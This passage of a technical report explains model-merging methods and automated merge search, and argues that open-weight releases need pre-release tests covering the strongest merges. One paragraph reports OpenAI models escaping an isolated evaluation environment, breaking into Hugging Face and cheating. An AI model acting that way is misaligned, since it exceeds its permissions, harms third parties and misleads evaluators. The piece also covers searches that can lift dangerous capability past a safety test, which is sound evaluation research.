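# Searching for the most dangerous merge: automated model merging and pre-release capability tests

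## Merging released models and testing them for dangerous capabilities

Model merging combines existing AI models into a new one without further training. It uses two or more models whose parameters are public, and either combines the parameters by simple arithmetic or runs layers from each model one after another. The merged model often keeps much of what the originals could do. Companies that publish powerful models increasingly test them beforehand for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack. They usually test the model they are about to publish. Once it is public, anyone can merge it with thousands of others and use software to search the possible merges for the one that scores highest on a test of their choice.

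### Released weights

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set most of them by pre-training the network on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for example to make the model follow instructions or get better at mathematics. A fine-tuned model normally has the same arrangement of weights as its base, with slightly different values, and most merging depends on this.

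An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, alter and copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such a release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot take back weights it has released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. So only tests run before release can lead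 a company to keep the weights private.

### Adding and subtracting weights

The arithmetic of merging starts from the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. It is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, one subtraction per weight, and so it records everything that fine-tuning changed. Writing θ for a full list of weights and τ for a task vector, the task vector of parent k is τ_k = θ_k − θ_base. To merge several parents, one adds their task vectors back onto the base, each multiplied by a chosen number λ:

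θ_new = θ_base + Σ λ_k τ_k

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula in this form and uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the recipe. A merge recipe is the full list of choices: the parents, the method, the λ for each parent, and the layers. The table applies the formula to an invented model with three weights and two parents, one fine-tuned on mathematics (A) and one on Japanese (B).

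| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Parent A | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.9 |
| Parent B | 1.2 | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| Task vector of A | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Task vector of B | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Merge, λ = 0.5 for both | 1.5 | 2.1 | −1.25 |
| Merge, λ = 1 for A and 0.5 for B | 1.9 | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| TIES merge (explained below) | 1.8 | 2.6 | −1.6 |

For weight 1 with both λ at 0.5, the sum is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.5. Changing just one λ gives a different model, which can be built without training.

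Ilharco and colleagues tested this on eight image-recognition tasks. A model built from two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialists, and a model built from all eight kept 91.2%. Crisostomi (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* that a task vector resembles a gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the weights. Adding two task vectors is then something like taking a training step on both tasks together, which may partly explain why the merged models stay accurate.

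A merge can also score higher than both of its parents. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, merged a medical model with a chat model, both descended from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the parents scored 38.4% and 35.9%, and a merge made by plain weighted averaging scored 39.1%. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the parents scored about 55% and the same merge scored 58.7%. These gains are modest and come from one pair of old, small models, but they show that the parents' scores do not set an upper limit on the merge's score.

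Researchers have used scores to select merges since the method began. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, tried adding each one's task vector to their own fine-tuned models, and kept whichever did best on held-out data. This raised the average score on four language tasks from 78.1 to 78.6.

### TIES, DARE and layer stacking

With plain addition, the parents' changes can partly cancel, as they do at weight 2 in the table. Parent A lowered that weight by 0.4 and parent B raised it by 0.6, so the even merge raises it by only 0.1, which may serve neither skill. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) designed *TIES-Merging* to deal with such interference. The method first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then picks the direction, up or down, with the larger total change and averages only the changes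 in that direction. If each parent in the example keeps its two largest changes, the merge uses A's +0.8 at weight 1, B's +0.6 at weight 2 because it outweighs A's −0.4, and B's −0.6 at weight 3, where it is the only change left. Across eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues found that models keeping only the largest 20% of their changes performed about as well as models keeping all of them.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", randomly removes changes from task vectors. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) delete each change with probability p and multiply the rest by 1/(1−p). With p = 0.9, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its size, so the expected size of every change stays the same. Because the model has billions of weights, the errors largely cancel, and Yu and colleagues could delete 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes with little loss. Sparser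 vectors also interfere with each other less when added together. DARE depends on the changes being tiny. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly moved weights by less than 0.002, but further pre-training on large amounts of text moved some by around 0.03, and DARE stopped working there.

Neither method always improves the result. In Goddard and colleagues' medical example, a combination of DARE and TIES scored 36.4% on the licensing questions, almost three points lower than plain averaging. People who merge models therefore tend to try several recipes and compare the results.

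A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. Layer stacking builds a new sequence from layers of several parent models without changing their weights. Hobbyists call it "FrankenMerging", and the result can have more layers than any parent. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) give a harmless example in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*. They put the upper layers of a base model on top of the lower layers of a version trained to suit human preferences, trying every possible split point in a 32-layer and a 28-layer model. As they took more layers from the preference-trained model, the variety of content in the answers generally moved from the base model's level towards that of the preference-trained one.

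Blending usually needs parents with a common base. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give two reasons. First, the units inside a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match leaves the network's output exactly the same. Two networks trained separately may therefore hold the same feature in different places, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from one base inherit its ordering. Second, fine-tuned siblings have weights that lie close together, which limits how much averaging can raise the loss (the measure of a model's error). If L bounds the curvature of the loss, the loss of an even average of parents with weights θ_1 and θ_2 exceeds their mean loss by at most (L/8)‖θ_1 − θ_2‖². Song and Zheng add that the parents must share an architecture, or there would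 be no matching weights to add. Stacking doesn't need a common base because it never adds weights from different models, though Akiba and colleagues describe good stacking recipes as much harder to find by hand.

MergeKit, the free software that Goddard and colleagues describe, reads a recipe from a short text file and can merge models on a laptop without a graphics processor. By 2024 people had used it to make thousands of models. Running and testing a large merged model is more demanding and accounts for most of the cost of a search.

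### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model would let someone do that they could not do before. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, recommends naming the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and the obstacle that the model removes. A model may have an impressive skill and still not remove the main obstacle. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, on models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. A score on written questions is thus evidence about only one step in the process, and it is better evidence about the risk from a trained expert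 with a laboratory than from a novice without one.

Companies turn scores into decisions by setting thresholds in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, quotes Amazon's policy, under which evaluators test a model before deployment and report any result above a critical threshold to senior leadership, who review the planned safeguards when deciding whether to deploy it. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues propose three zones. Green means full release and requires acceptable risk from both the original model and modified versions. Yellow means restricted or staged access, and red means no release for the time being. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, including versions it had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, contributed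 to the decision to release the model.

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of frontier open-weight models and found that most report no tests of modified versions; gpt-oss was the only model they knew of with adversarial fine-tuning results from before release. Developers normally test only the released model itself. Tse and colleagues ask them to consider a whole distribution of downstream variants, and list merging among the modifications that worst-case analysis has to cover. Outside evaluators may be unable to test such variants. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that these evaluators often get limited access and little time, and an evaluator who can only send prompts to a model cannot merge it with another.

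### Search as an adversary

Let C(r) be the dangerous capability of the model that recipe r produces, and T the threshold for release. A standard evaluation estimates C for one trivial recipe, the new model with nothing mixed in. The relevant quantity after release is the largest C(r) over all recipes that include the new model. It should be compared with T, and also with the largest C(r) that people could already reach by merging older models, since only that difference is the marginal risk of the release. Suppose T is 60 and the new model scores 40 alone, but the best merge that includes it would score 65. If the best merge without it would score 63, the release exceeds the threshold but adds only 2 points. If the best merge without it would score 45, the release adds 20 points that a test of the new model alone would miss.

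A merge search is an automated procedure that proposes recipes, builds and scores the merges, and uses the scores to propose better recipes. Its objective, the score it tries to raise, can be any test that returns a number. When evaluators hope that score will be low, the search is adversarial to the evaluation, whatever the motives of the person running it, because it selects the very models for which a reassuring verdict would be wrong. A tester who runs the search the week before release and a misuser who runs it afterward do the same computation but use the resulting model differently. Someone with no interest in harm may run a similar search, for instance by looking for the merge that does best on programming tests when programming skill also helps in cyberattacks.

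A successful merge search and cheating on a test both produce an unexpectedly high score, but the search yields a model that really can do more. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into Hugging Face's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score earned that way overstates how well the models can do the tasks on the test, although the break-in was itself alarming evidence of ability. Testers should discard such a score, but they should believe a strong merge's score if it holds up on fresh questions, since a search can also turn up merges that scored well by chance.

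### Sampling, searching and bounding

Casper and colleagues say that testing every possible modification would take too much computation, and no developer could build and score every merge. A tester who wants to cover merges can use one of three approaches or combine them.

The simplest method is to draw merge recipes at random from a stated range, build the merges and test them. This estimates what share of merges in that range exceed the threshold. It is poor at finding dangerous recipes that are rare, and a misuser with a search procedure needs to find only one.

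An automated search looks directly for the rare merge recipe that produces a dangerous model. Finding a merge that scores above the threshold, and still does so on fresh questions, shows that such a merge exists, but failing to find one is less conclusive because a longer or better search might have succeeded. No published study appears to have run a merge search with a dangerous-capability test as its objective, so the case for this option relies on searches for harmless skills such as mathematics in Japanese.

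The remaining option is to bound the worst case using an attack thought to be stronger than merging, such as malicious fine-tuning. The tester treats the capability level this attack reaches as a ceiling for merges too. Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds than ordinary testing. However, an attack that reaches some level proves only that the worst case is at least that bad. Treating that level as a ceiling assumes that no merge exceeds it, which requires separate evidence.

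## How many merges are possible and how their abilities vary

A tester can sample, search or bound the merges of a new model. Which approach works best depends on how many merges there are and how much they differ in ability.

### Counting the recipes

A set of n fine-tuned versions of one base model has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, since each version is either included or left out. Twelve versions give 4,095 subsets, of which 4,083 contain two or more models. The 427 compatible models that Ilharco and colleagues found on Hugging Face in 2022 would give 90,951 pairs, about 12.9 million triples and more than 10¹²⁸ subsets in all.

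The choice of merging weights multiplies these numbers. If each of twelve parents can have any λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 11¹² recipes, about 3 trillion. If λ can also differ between the layers of a 32-layer model, the number of recipes has 400 digits. There are fewer distinct models than recipes, because a small change in λ usually gives nearly the same model.

For layer stacking, Akiba and colleagues consider two models with 32 layers each, 64 in total, and a path of 60 steps. Each step either goes through one of the 64 layers or is skipped, so there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸. Their early experiments suggested that repeating or reordering layers often harmed the merged model. They therefore listed the 64 layers in their original order three times and let the search include or exclude each of the 192 entries. This leaves 2¹⁹² possible selections, or about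 6 × 10⁵⁷, some of which describe the same path.

The number of possible merges also keeps growing. A thirteenth fine-tuned version raises the number of subsets from 4,095 to 8,191, and each later version roughly doubles it again. A new base model has no public fine-tuned versions on the day of its release, so nearly all of its possible merges by addition appear afterward. Merged models can also serve as parents. Akiba and colleagues got their best result by stacking the layers of a merged model with those of one of its own parents.

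A bigger space can be harder to exploit. When Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models to three useful parents, their search found a merge that scored 40.8, down from 50.0 with the three parents alone. Every merge of the original three was still available, since a recipe can give the other eight no weight, but the search had become harder. The spread of ability across the space matters to a tester because a few dozen merges fairly represent the rest only if almost all merges score alike.

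### Random merges of public models

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, measured how much merges vary in ability when the models were not designed to fit together. They took four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. The versions of the smallest Llama include models for mathematics, safety and judging offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. For each base model, they drew 15 random subsets of each size (two, four, six, eight and ten versions), merged each subset with equal weights, and also merged all twelve. This covers at most 76 of the 4,083 possible subsets of two or more versions. They then averaged each merge's accuracy over 16 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reasoning.

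Of the six merging methods compared, only plain addition of task vectors reliably and noticeably improved on the base model. The table gives its results. Each cell with two figures shows the share of merges that beat the comparison model, then the mean difference in percentage points.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the base model | 50.3 | 56.9 | 55.3 | 58.8 |
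| Score given for the best parent | 50.4 | 59.0 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| 2 parents, against the base | 20%, −0.27 | 60%, +0.38 | 47%, −0.09 | 67%, −0.09 |
| 4 parents, against the base | 80%, +0.39 | 93%, +1.05 | 80%, +0.17 | 100%, +0.39 |
| All 12, against the base | +0.89 | +1.56 | +0.88 | +0.74 |
| 2 parents, against the best parent | 20%, −0.34 | 13%, −1.76 | 93%, +0.76 | 80%, +0.66 |
| 4 parents, against the best parent | 80%, +0.32 | 0%, −1.09 | 100%, +1.02 | 100%, +1.14 |
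| All 12, against the best parent | +0.82 | −0.58 | +1.72 | +1.49 |

With six or more parents, every sampled merge by plain addition beat its base model, but the average gain was about one point or less. TIES merges beat the base in 75% to 87% of cases, depending on the number of parents, but their average gain never exceeded 0.18 points. Two newer methods, Iso-C and TSV-Merge, break the task vectors down into their main directions of change before merging them. Both did worse as the number of parents grew. Merges of all twelve versions averaged 5.4 points below the base with Iso-C and 2.4 points below with TSV-Merge.

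The comparison with the best parent is less reliable than the comparison with the base. Hitit and colleagues use one fixed score for the best fine-tuned version, but in their own figures 17% of single versions score higher than this for each Llama model, 67% for the larger Qwen and 75% for the smaller one. For both Qwen models the fixed score is below the base, although a quarter to a third of the single versions beat the base. The true best parent must therefore score above the base for all four models, so a merge's lead over the best parent must be smaller than its lead over the base. For three of the models, even a merge of all twelve parents beats the best parent by less than 0.9 points, if at all. For the larger Llama, merging all twelve falls short of the best parent by more than the table indicates.

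The geometry of the task vectors explains why the gains are so small. Hitit and colleagues found that the task vectors of these unrelated models were almost perpendicular to one another. Their software divided the sum of the vectors by the total weight, which turned addition into averaging. The average of k perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 1/√k as long as each of them, so with twelve parents it is less than a third as long. The merged model therefore stays close to the base, and merging can neither harm nor improve it much. Multiplying the averaged vector by anything from 0.1 to 1.9 hardly changed the accuracy of the twelve-parent merge, although a factor of 10 lowered it. Many nominally different recipes therefore gave models of about the same ability. When they added the vectors without dividing, accuracy fell quickly as the factor grew.

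An average over 16 benchmarks can also hide large changes on one of them. The largest gain on a single benchmark was about 13%, on a test of physical reasoning, from the Iso-C merge of all twelve versions of the smallest Llama. That merge scored 2.5 points below the base overall, but someone who wanted only one ability would accept the lower average.

Skills from clearly separate fields seem to combine more easily. Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics models with three medical models, all derived from the larger Qwen model. The merge of all six did about as well on mathematics as a merge of the mathematics models alone, and about as well on medicine as a merge of the medical models alone.

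### A scaling law for the average merge

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, worked with far more merges and with parents they had trained themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on nine subjects: five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They then built 10,866 merged models by four methods. Their measure was cross-entropy loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a text it has not seen. For a model with N weights and k parents, this formula fits the average loss closely:

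E[L | N, k] = L* + B·N^(−β) + A₀·N^(−γ) / (k + b)

The average is over the different ways to choose k parents from the pool. The first two terms form a floor, the loss that remains however many parents are added. Part of the floor, L*, is fixed, and the rest shrinks as models get larger. The last term, the tail, shrinks as k grows. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and b is usually small. If b is zero, going from one parent to two removes half of the one-parent tail, while going from five to six removes only a thirtieth of it. For models with 32 billion weights, the average loss fell from 0.493 with one parent to 0.430 with nine. Across sizes and subjects, five parents typically gave 85% of the gain from nine. The formula predicted the rest of the curve when fitted only to the results for one, two and four parents.

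The shape of the tail follows from averaging. An equal-weight merge moves the base model by c times the average of k task vectors, where c is a fixed scale. Let μ be the mean of all the task vectors one might draw, and let ε be the extra displacement due to the particular k in the merge. If the draws are independent and Σ is the covariance of a single task vector, the covariance of ε is c²Σ/k. This is the familiar rule that an average of k measurements has 1/k of the variance of one. Near the point θ_base + cμ, the loss is approximately

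L(θ_base + cμ + ε) ≈ L(θ_base + cμ) + a·ε + ½ εᵀHε

where a is the slope of the loss at that point and H its curvature. Over many draws ε averages to zero, so the slope term drops out of the mean. The curvature term stays, because deviations in opposite directions both raise the loss when the surface curves upward. Its mean is ½c²Tr(HΣ)/k, which is the tail.

The slope term affects how much merges differ from one another. Its variance is c²aᵀΣa/k, so the standard deviation of the loss falls roughly as 1/√k. Merges of many parents resemble one another because each parent's peculiarities count for less.

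Wang and colleagues observed this narrowing, but part of it comes from the small pool. With models of 0.5 billion weights, the variance of the chemistry loss fell 36-fold, from 0.0385 with one parent to 0.00108 with eight, whereas the 1/k rule predicts an eightfold drop. In a pool of nine models, any two different sets of eight share seven members, so their merges are bound to be similar. The narrowing started later in a larger pool of sixteen models, where the standard deviation rose from 0.031 with two parents to 0.046 with six and fell to 0.016 only at fourteen.

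### The average merge and the best one

The scaling law describes the average over subsets, for merges with equal weights. Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover learned weights, and a misuser would choose both the parents and their weights. The best merge can have a much lower loss than the average one. Suppose a model has a single weight x and a loss of (x − 1)², and that half of the available parents have x = 0 and the other half x = 2. Every parent then has a loss of 1. Random pairs have an average loss of 1/2, and random groups of four have 1/4, as the 1/k rule predicts. But someone who picks one parent of each kind gets a loss of zero with only two parents, while the average approaches zero slowly as the groups get larger.

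With real models, the difference can be reversed. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B into five specialists, merged them by plain addition in all 31 possible combinations, and scored each on standard benchmarks. The table shows the results on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

| Number of parents | Subsets | Lowest score | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
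| 1 | 5 | 1.6% | 18.0% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.0% | 22.3% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 10 | 5.0% | 25.4% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 12.2% | 26.8% | 32.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 27.2% | 27.2% | 27.2% |

As parents are added, the average mathematics score rises but the best score falls, because one specialist is much better at mathematics than the other four and every equal-weight merge dilutes its ability. Grade-school word problems showed the same pattern, with a best score of 83.5% for a single specialist and 67.9% for the merge of all five. A tester who saw only the averages would conclude that more parents make a stronger mathematics model, even though the strongest model is a single specialist.

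On five other tests, which cover school science, common sense, general knowledge and programming, the best merge beat the best specialist by between 0.2 and 1.6 points. These are the highest scores among 26 merges tested on the same questions, so some of the smaller leads may be luck. Refusal rates varied much more. The specialist that refused most often turned down 82% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test set, while merges that included it refused between 43% and 86%.

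Wang and colleagues do not claim that their formula holds for benchmark scores, which are noisier than the loss and often stop improving after about three parents. Dangerous-capability evaluations produce scores of this kind, so a curve fitted to the loss would poorly predict even their average result.

### Predicting failures

Some merges lose most of what their parents could do. Lee, Eo and colleagues examined 22 merges from four model families, each with two to eight parents, in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026). Seven collapsed, meaning that they averaged more than 10 points below the base model across six benchmarks or could no longer predict ordinary text. The other 15 scored within a point of the base model or beat it. In one collapse, a mathematics specialist that averaged 61.5% and a programming specialist that averaged 64.8% produced a merge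 that averaged 49.5%. Their shared base model scored 68.0%.

Lee and colleagues predict such collapses from the weights alone, before anyone builds the merge. They scale the parents' task vectors to equal length and compute, for each weight, the variance of the changes across parents. A weight that one parent raises by 0.6 and another lowers by 0.4 has a variance of 0.25. If both raise it by 0.5, the variance is zero. The score is

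interference = c·√(Ī / K)

where Ī is the average variance over the weights considered, K is the number of parents and c is the factor by which the recipe multiplies the averaged task vector. The reasoning resembles the derivation of the scaling law. If the parents' disagreements are independent noise, averaging K of them leaves a disturbance of this size in the merged model.

Scores above a threshold of 0.0019 flagged five of the seven collapses and none of the 15 harmless merges. Lee and colleagues made 14 predictions before testing the merges, and 12 were right. Both errors were collapses with scores below the threshold. One was a merge of a programming model with its own instruction-tuned version, which reached only 39.3%, compared with 68.1% for the base model, even though its score was a tenth of the threshold. The sample was small, at 22 merges, and the threshold may need adjusting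 for other model families.

Collapse depends on the recipe as well as the parents. When Lee and colleagues shrank the combined change from the mathematics and programming specialists to 2.2% of its length, the merge reached 68.1%, level with the base model. A bad result for one choice of λ therefore does not show that two parents are harmless together. The score can help a searcher or tester avoid building many useless merges, but it was not designed to identify unusually strong ones.

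In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied which skills survive merging. They gave each fine-tuned update a mergeability score, which is its average success on its own task after being merged with others chosen at random. In one experiment, they trained a separate small update for each of 824 factual questions that Llama 3.2 3B had answered wrongly, and 639 of the updates fixed the error. Updates survived merging best when the base model had already given the right answer nearly as much probability as its most probable wrong answer. Across 81 language tasks on a different base model, updates for tasks that the base already did fairly well also survived best. If this holds for larger models and harder skills, merges will most easily preserve abilities that the base model almost has, and a base model's narrow failure on a capability test would be a reason to examine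 its merges more closely.

Rahamim and colleagues conclude that mergeability depends mainly on the update itself, because their most robust updates survived whichever partners they were merged with. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, disagree. They merged all 190 pairs of 20 image classifiers by five methods and tried to predict how much of the specialists' accuracy each merge would keep. Their predictor combined 28 measurements of each pair, such as the angle between the task vectors and the similarity of the parents' gradients. On pairs that included a task it had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.70 with the results, depending on the method and model size, which accounts for a fifth to a half of the variation. Different measurements mattered for different methods, though similar gradients helped with all of them.

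The two results may be compatible, because Rahamim and colleagues mostly used one merging method and small add-on updates to language models, while Zhou and colleagues compared several methods on fully fine-tuned image models. Anyone screening merges of large language models can't yet rely on a score measured for each parent separately. Both groups measured how well a merge keeps its parents' skills, so neither predictor was built to find merges that surpass their parents.

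### The strongest merges

The evidence suggests that how far the best merges score above the rest depends on the kind of skill. When a single parent already has the skill, as with the mathematics specialist on MATH-500, equal-weight merging mostly dilutes it, and the best model may be that parent. Merging can improve more on the parents when a task needs two skills that come from different parents. The three parents that Akiba and colleagues used scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% on mathematics problems in Japanese, because one was good at Japanese and the other two at mathematics. With standard settings and no search, a TIES merge of the three scored 4.4%, a combination of DARE and TIES scored 35.2%, and a merge that stacked their layers scored zero. Searched merges of the same models reached 55.2%, nearly twice the best parent's score.

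Results on a dangerous-capability test that quizzes one narrow subject may resemble those on MATH-500, while results on a long task that needs specialist knowledge, planning and programming may be more like those on mathematics in Japanese.

These studies did not measure how rare merges become as their scores rise. Hitit and colleagues drew 15 subsets at a time and gave all parents equal weight, and Wang and colleagues varied the subsets much more than the weights. Neither group scored thousands of differently weighted recipes on one task that combines skills. Estimating the best merge's score from their averages and spreads therefore requires an assumption about how quickly strong merges become rare. For a given set of parents, we can't tell from these data whether the best of a million recipes would beat the best of fifteen by two points or by twenty, or whether that margin grows or shrinks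 in larger models.

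## How automated search finds strong merges

Developers can find a strong merge without knowing how rare strong merges are. Akiba and colleagues needed only 1,000 trials to find a merge that beat all its parent models at mathematics in Japanese.

### The search loop

Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Mergenetic*, present free software for such searches. The user chooses the parents, a merging method, a set of questions and a rule for marking the answers. The software writes every merge recipe as a list of numbers. For two parents A and B combined by plain addition, the list is just (λ_A, λ_B). The search then goes through these steps:

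1. Draw a batch of recipes, called a population, at random.
2. Build the merge for each recipe and score its answers.
3. Make new recipes out of the best ones, for example by taking some numbers from one good recipe and some from another, then changing a few at random.
4. Build and score the new merges, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Rebuild the best merge and test it on questions that played no part in the search.

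Minut and colleagues offer 19 algorithms for step 3 and a connection to more than 8,000 ready-made tests, and they let users write their own marking rule. MergeKit, the merging software described earlier, can also run searches, but only with the CMA-ES algorithm.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES stands for "covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy". Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes it as a method for black-box problems, in which the only available information about a candidate is its score. It draws each new recipe x from a bell-shaped distribution:

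x = m + σ·N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the distribution, the step size σ sets how far the draws spread, and N(0, C) is random noise with covariance matrix C. This matrix determines the directions in which the draws spread most and which numbers tend to rise or fall together. The algorithm updates m, σ and C after each generation.

The table shows an invented first generation for two parents. The search starts at m = (0.5, 0.5) with a step size of 1/6, the same starting values Akiba and colleagues used. The generation has six candidates, the default population size when searching over two numbers.

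| Candidate | λ_A | λ_B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 43 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 35 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 29 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 27 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 24 |

The new centre is a weighted average of the best candidates. One simple rule from Hansen is to keep about half of all the candidates and reduce their weights steadily with rank, which here gives weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The new λ_A is 0.72 × 3/6 + 0.54 × 2/6 + 0.60 × 1/6 = 0.64, and the new λ_B is 0.62. The search then samples the next six recipes around that point.

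The update also tilts the covariance matrix C, because the two best candidates used more of both parents than the starting point did. Later draws will therefore more often raise or lower both weights together. If the good recipes lie along a narrow ridge, the draws gradually spread out along it. The algorithm also tracks how the centre has moved, which *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) likens to momentum in ordinary training. The step size grows when successive moves point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out, which narrows the search.

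CMA-ES uses only the order of the candidates, so scores of 90, 50 and 36 for the three best would have led to exactly the same update as 43, 38 and 35. *Configuration Tuning for ISAC* (2026), a paper on wireless systems, points out that CMA-ES therefore tolerates moderate noise in the scores. The score also need not change smoothly with the weights, which suits tests that count right answers. Hansen does not set finding the best possible candidate as the goal, because in practice that is often neither feasible nor relevant. A CMA-ES search produces a good recipe but does not prove that it is the best one.

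### Predicting scores before building merges

Bayesian optimisation tries to get more out of each merge that it builds. It fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts a merge's score from its recipe and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A second formula, the acquisition function, uses both figures to choose the next recipe to build. A common choice is the expected improvement:

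EI(s) = E[max(0, f(s) − f_best)]

Here f(s) is the unknown score of recipe s and f_best is the highest score so far. Suppose the best merge so far has scored 50. The surrogate predicts 50 for one recipe, with a standard deviation of 1, and 48 for another, with a standard deviation of 6. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.4 points for the first recipe and 1.5 for the second, so the search builds the second despite its lower predicted score. It then adds the result to the surrogate's data and repeats the cycle.

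*AUTOMERGE* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the choice of merging technique as well as its settings. It splits the parents into blocks wherever the data flowing through the network changes shape. For each block, the search selects one of five techniques, a weight, and the share of changes to keep. It starts from 20 recipes spread evenly over the space and runs for 200 rounds. Testing every merge in full would take too long, so the search uses losses to score them. For each parent's task, it divides the parent's loss by the merge's loss, then takes the harmonic mean of the two ratios, which is high only if both are high.

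The benefit of automated search depended on the kind of model. Lu and colleagues merged a chat model with a programming model, both based on Llama 2. Their merge retained 105.3% of the parent's skill in programming and 103.6% in following instructions, against 104.7% and 101.1% for the best fixed recipe. The programming figure is an average of six ratios, including 144% for explaining Java code. On writing code, the merge scored below the programming parent in all three languages tested. Its programming scores were almost identical to those of plain addition with a weight of 0.5, so search improved them very little. Search helped more with image classifiers that mix two kinds of network. The searched merge kept 90.8% of one parent's accuracy and 85.1% of the other's, compared with 79.4% and 82.5% for plain averaging.

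When Lu and colleagues repeated the image search without dividing the models into blocks, the merge kept only 62.8% and 72.8%. Plain averaging, which was one of the recipes that search could have returned, does much better. A search can therefore miss a good recipe within its own range, perhaps here because it compared losses while the final test measured accuracy.

### Searching for several goals at once

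A harmonic mean combines the scores on two goals into one number, but other searches keep the scores separate. The NSGA-II algorithm, which Minut and colleagues include in their software, ranks one merge below another only if the second is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose merge P scores 50 on mathematics and 70 on fluency, merge Q scores 45 and 80, and merge R scores 44 and 69. R drops out because P beats it on both goals, while P and Q stay. The search returns a set of merges with different trade-offs, and the user picks one.

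Minut and colleagues merged four models fine-tuned for Italian, English, German and Dutch, using a separate score for each language. The merge beat all four parents, by up to 19% on a set of school science questions. Someone testing a new model could use the same approach to see how much general ability a merge must lose to score high on one test.

### The Japanese mathematics experiment

Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo first published their experiment in 2024, and it appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The three parent models were fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion parameters: a Japanese model and two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. The test was 250 grade-school word problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese, so a mathematics model got no credit for solving a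 problem in English.

The search used 1,069 other problems, which the team had translated from the test set of GSM8K, an English collection. The team first considered using its training set, but the mathematics models had already trained on it, so scores on those problems were a poor measure of ability.

They chose to combine DARE and TIES, and had CMA-ES adjust only two numbers for each of the three parents, its weight and its density (the share of its changes to keep). The default population for six numbers is nine, so 1,000 trials made about 111 generations. In each trial, they built a merge and marked its answers to all 1,069 problems. The merge that scored highest in the search scored 52.0% on the test. The table compares it with the alternatives, and "General Japanese" is an average over nine language tasks.

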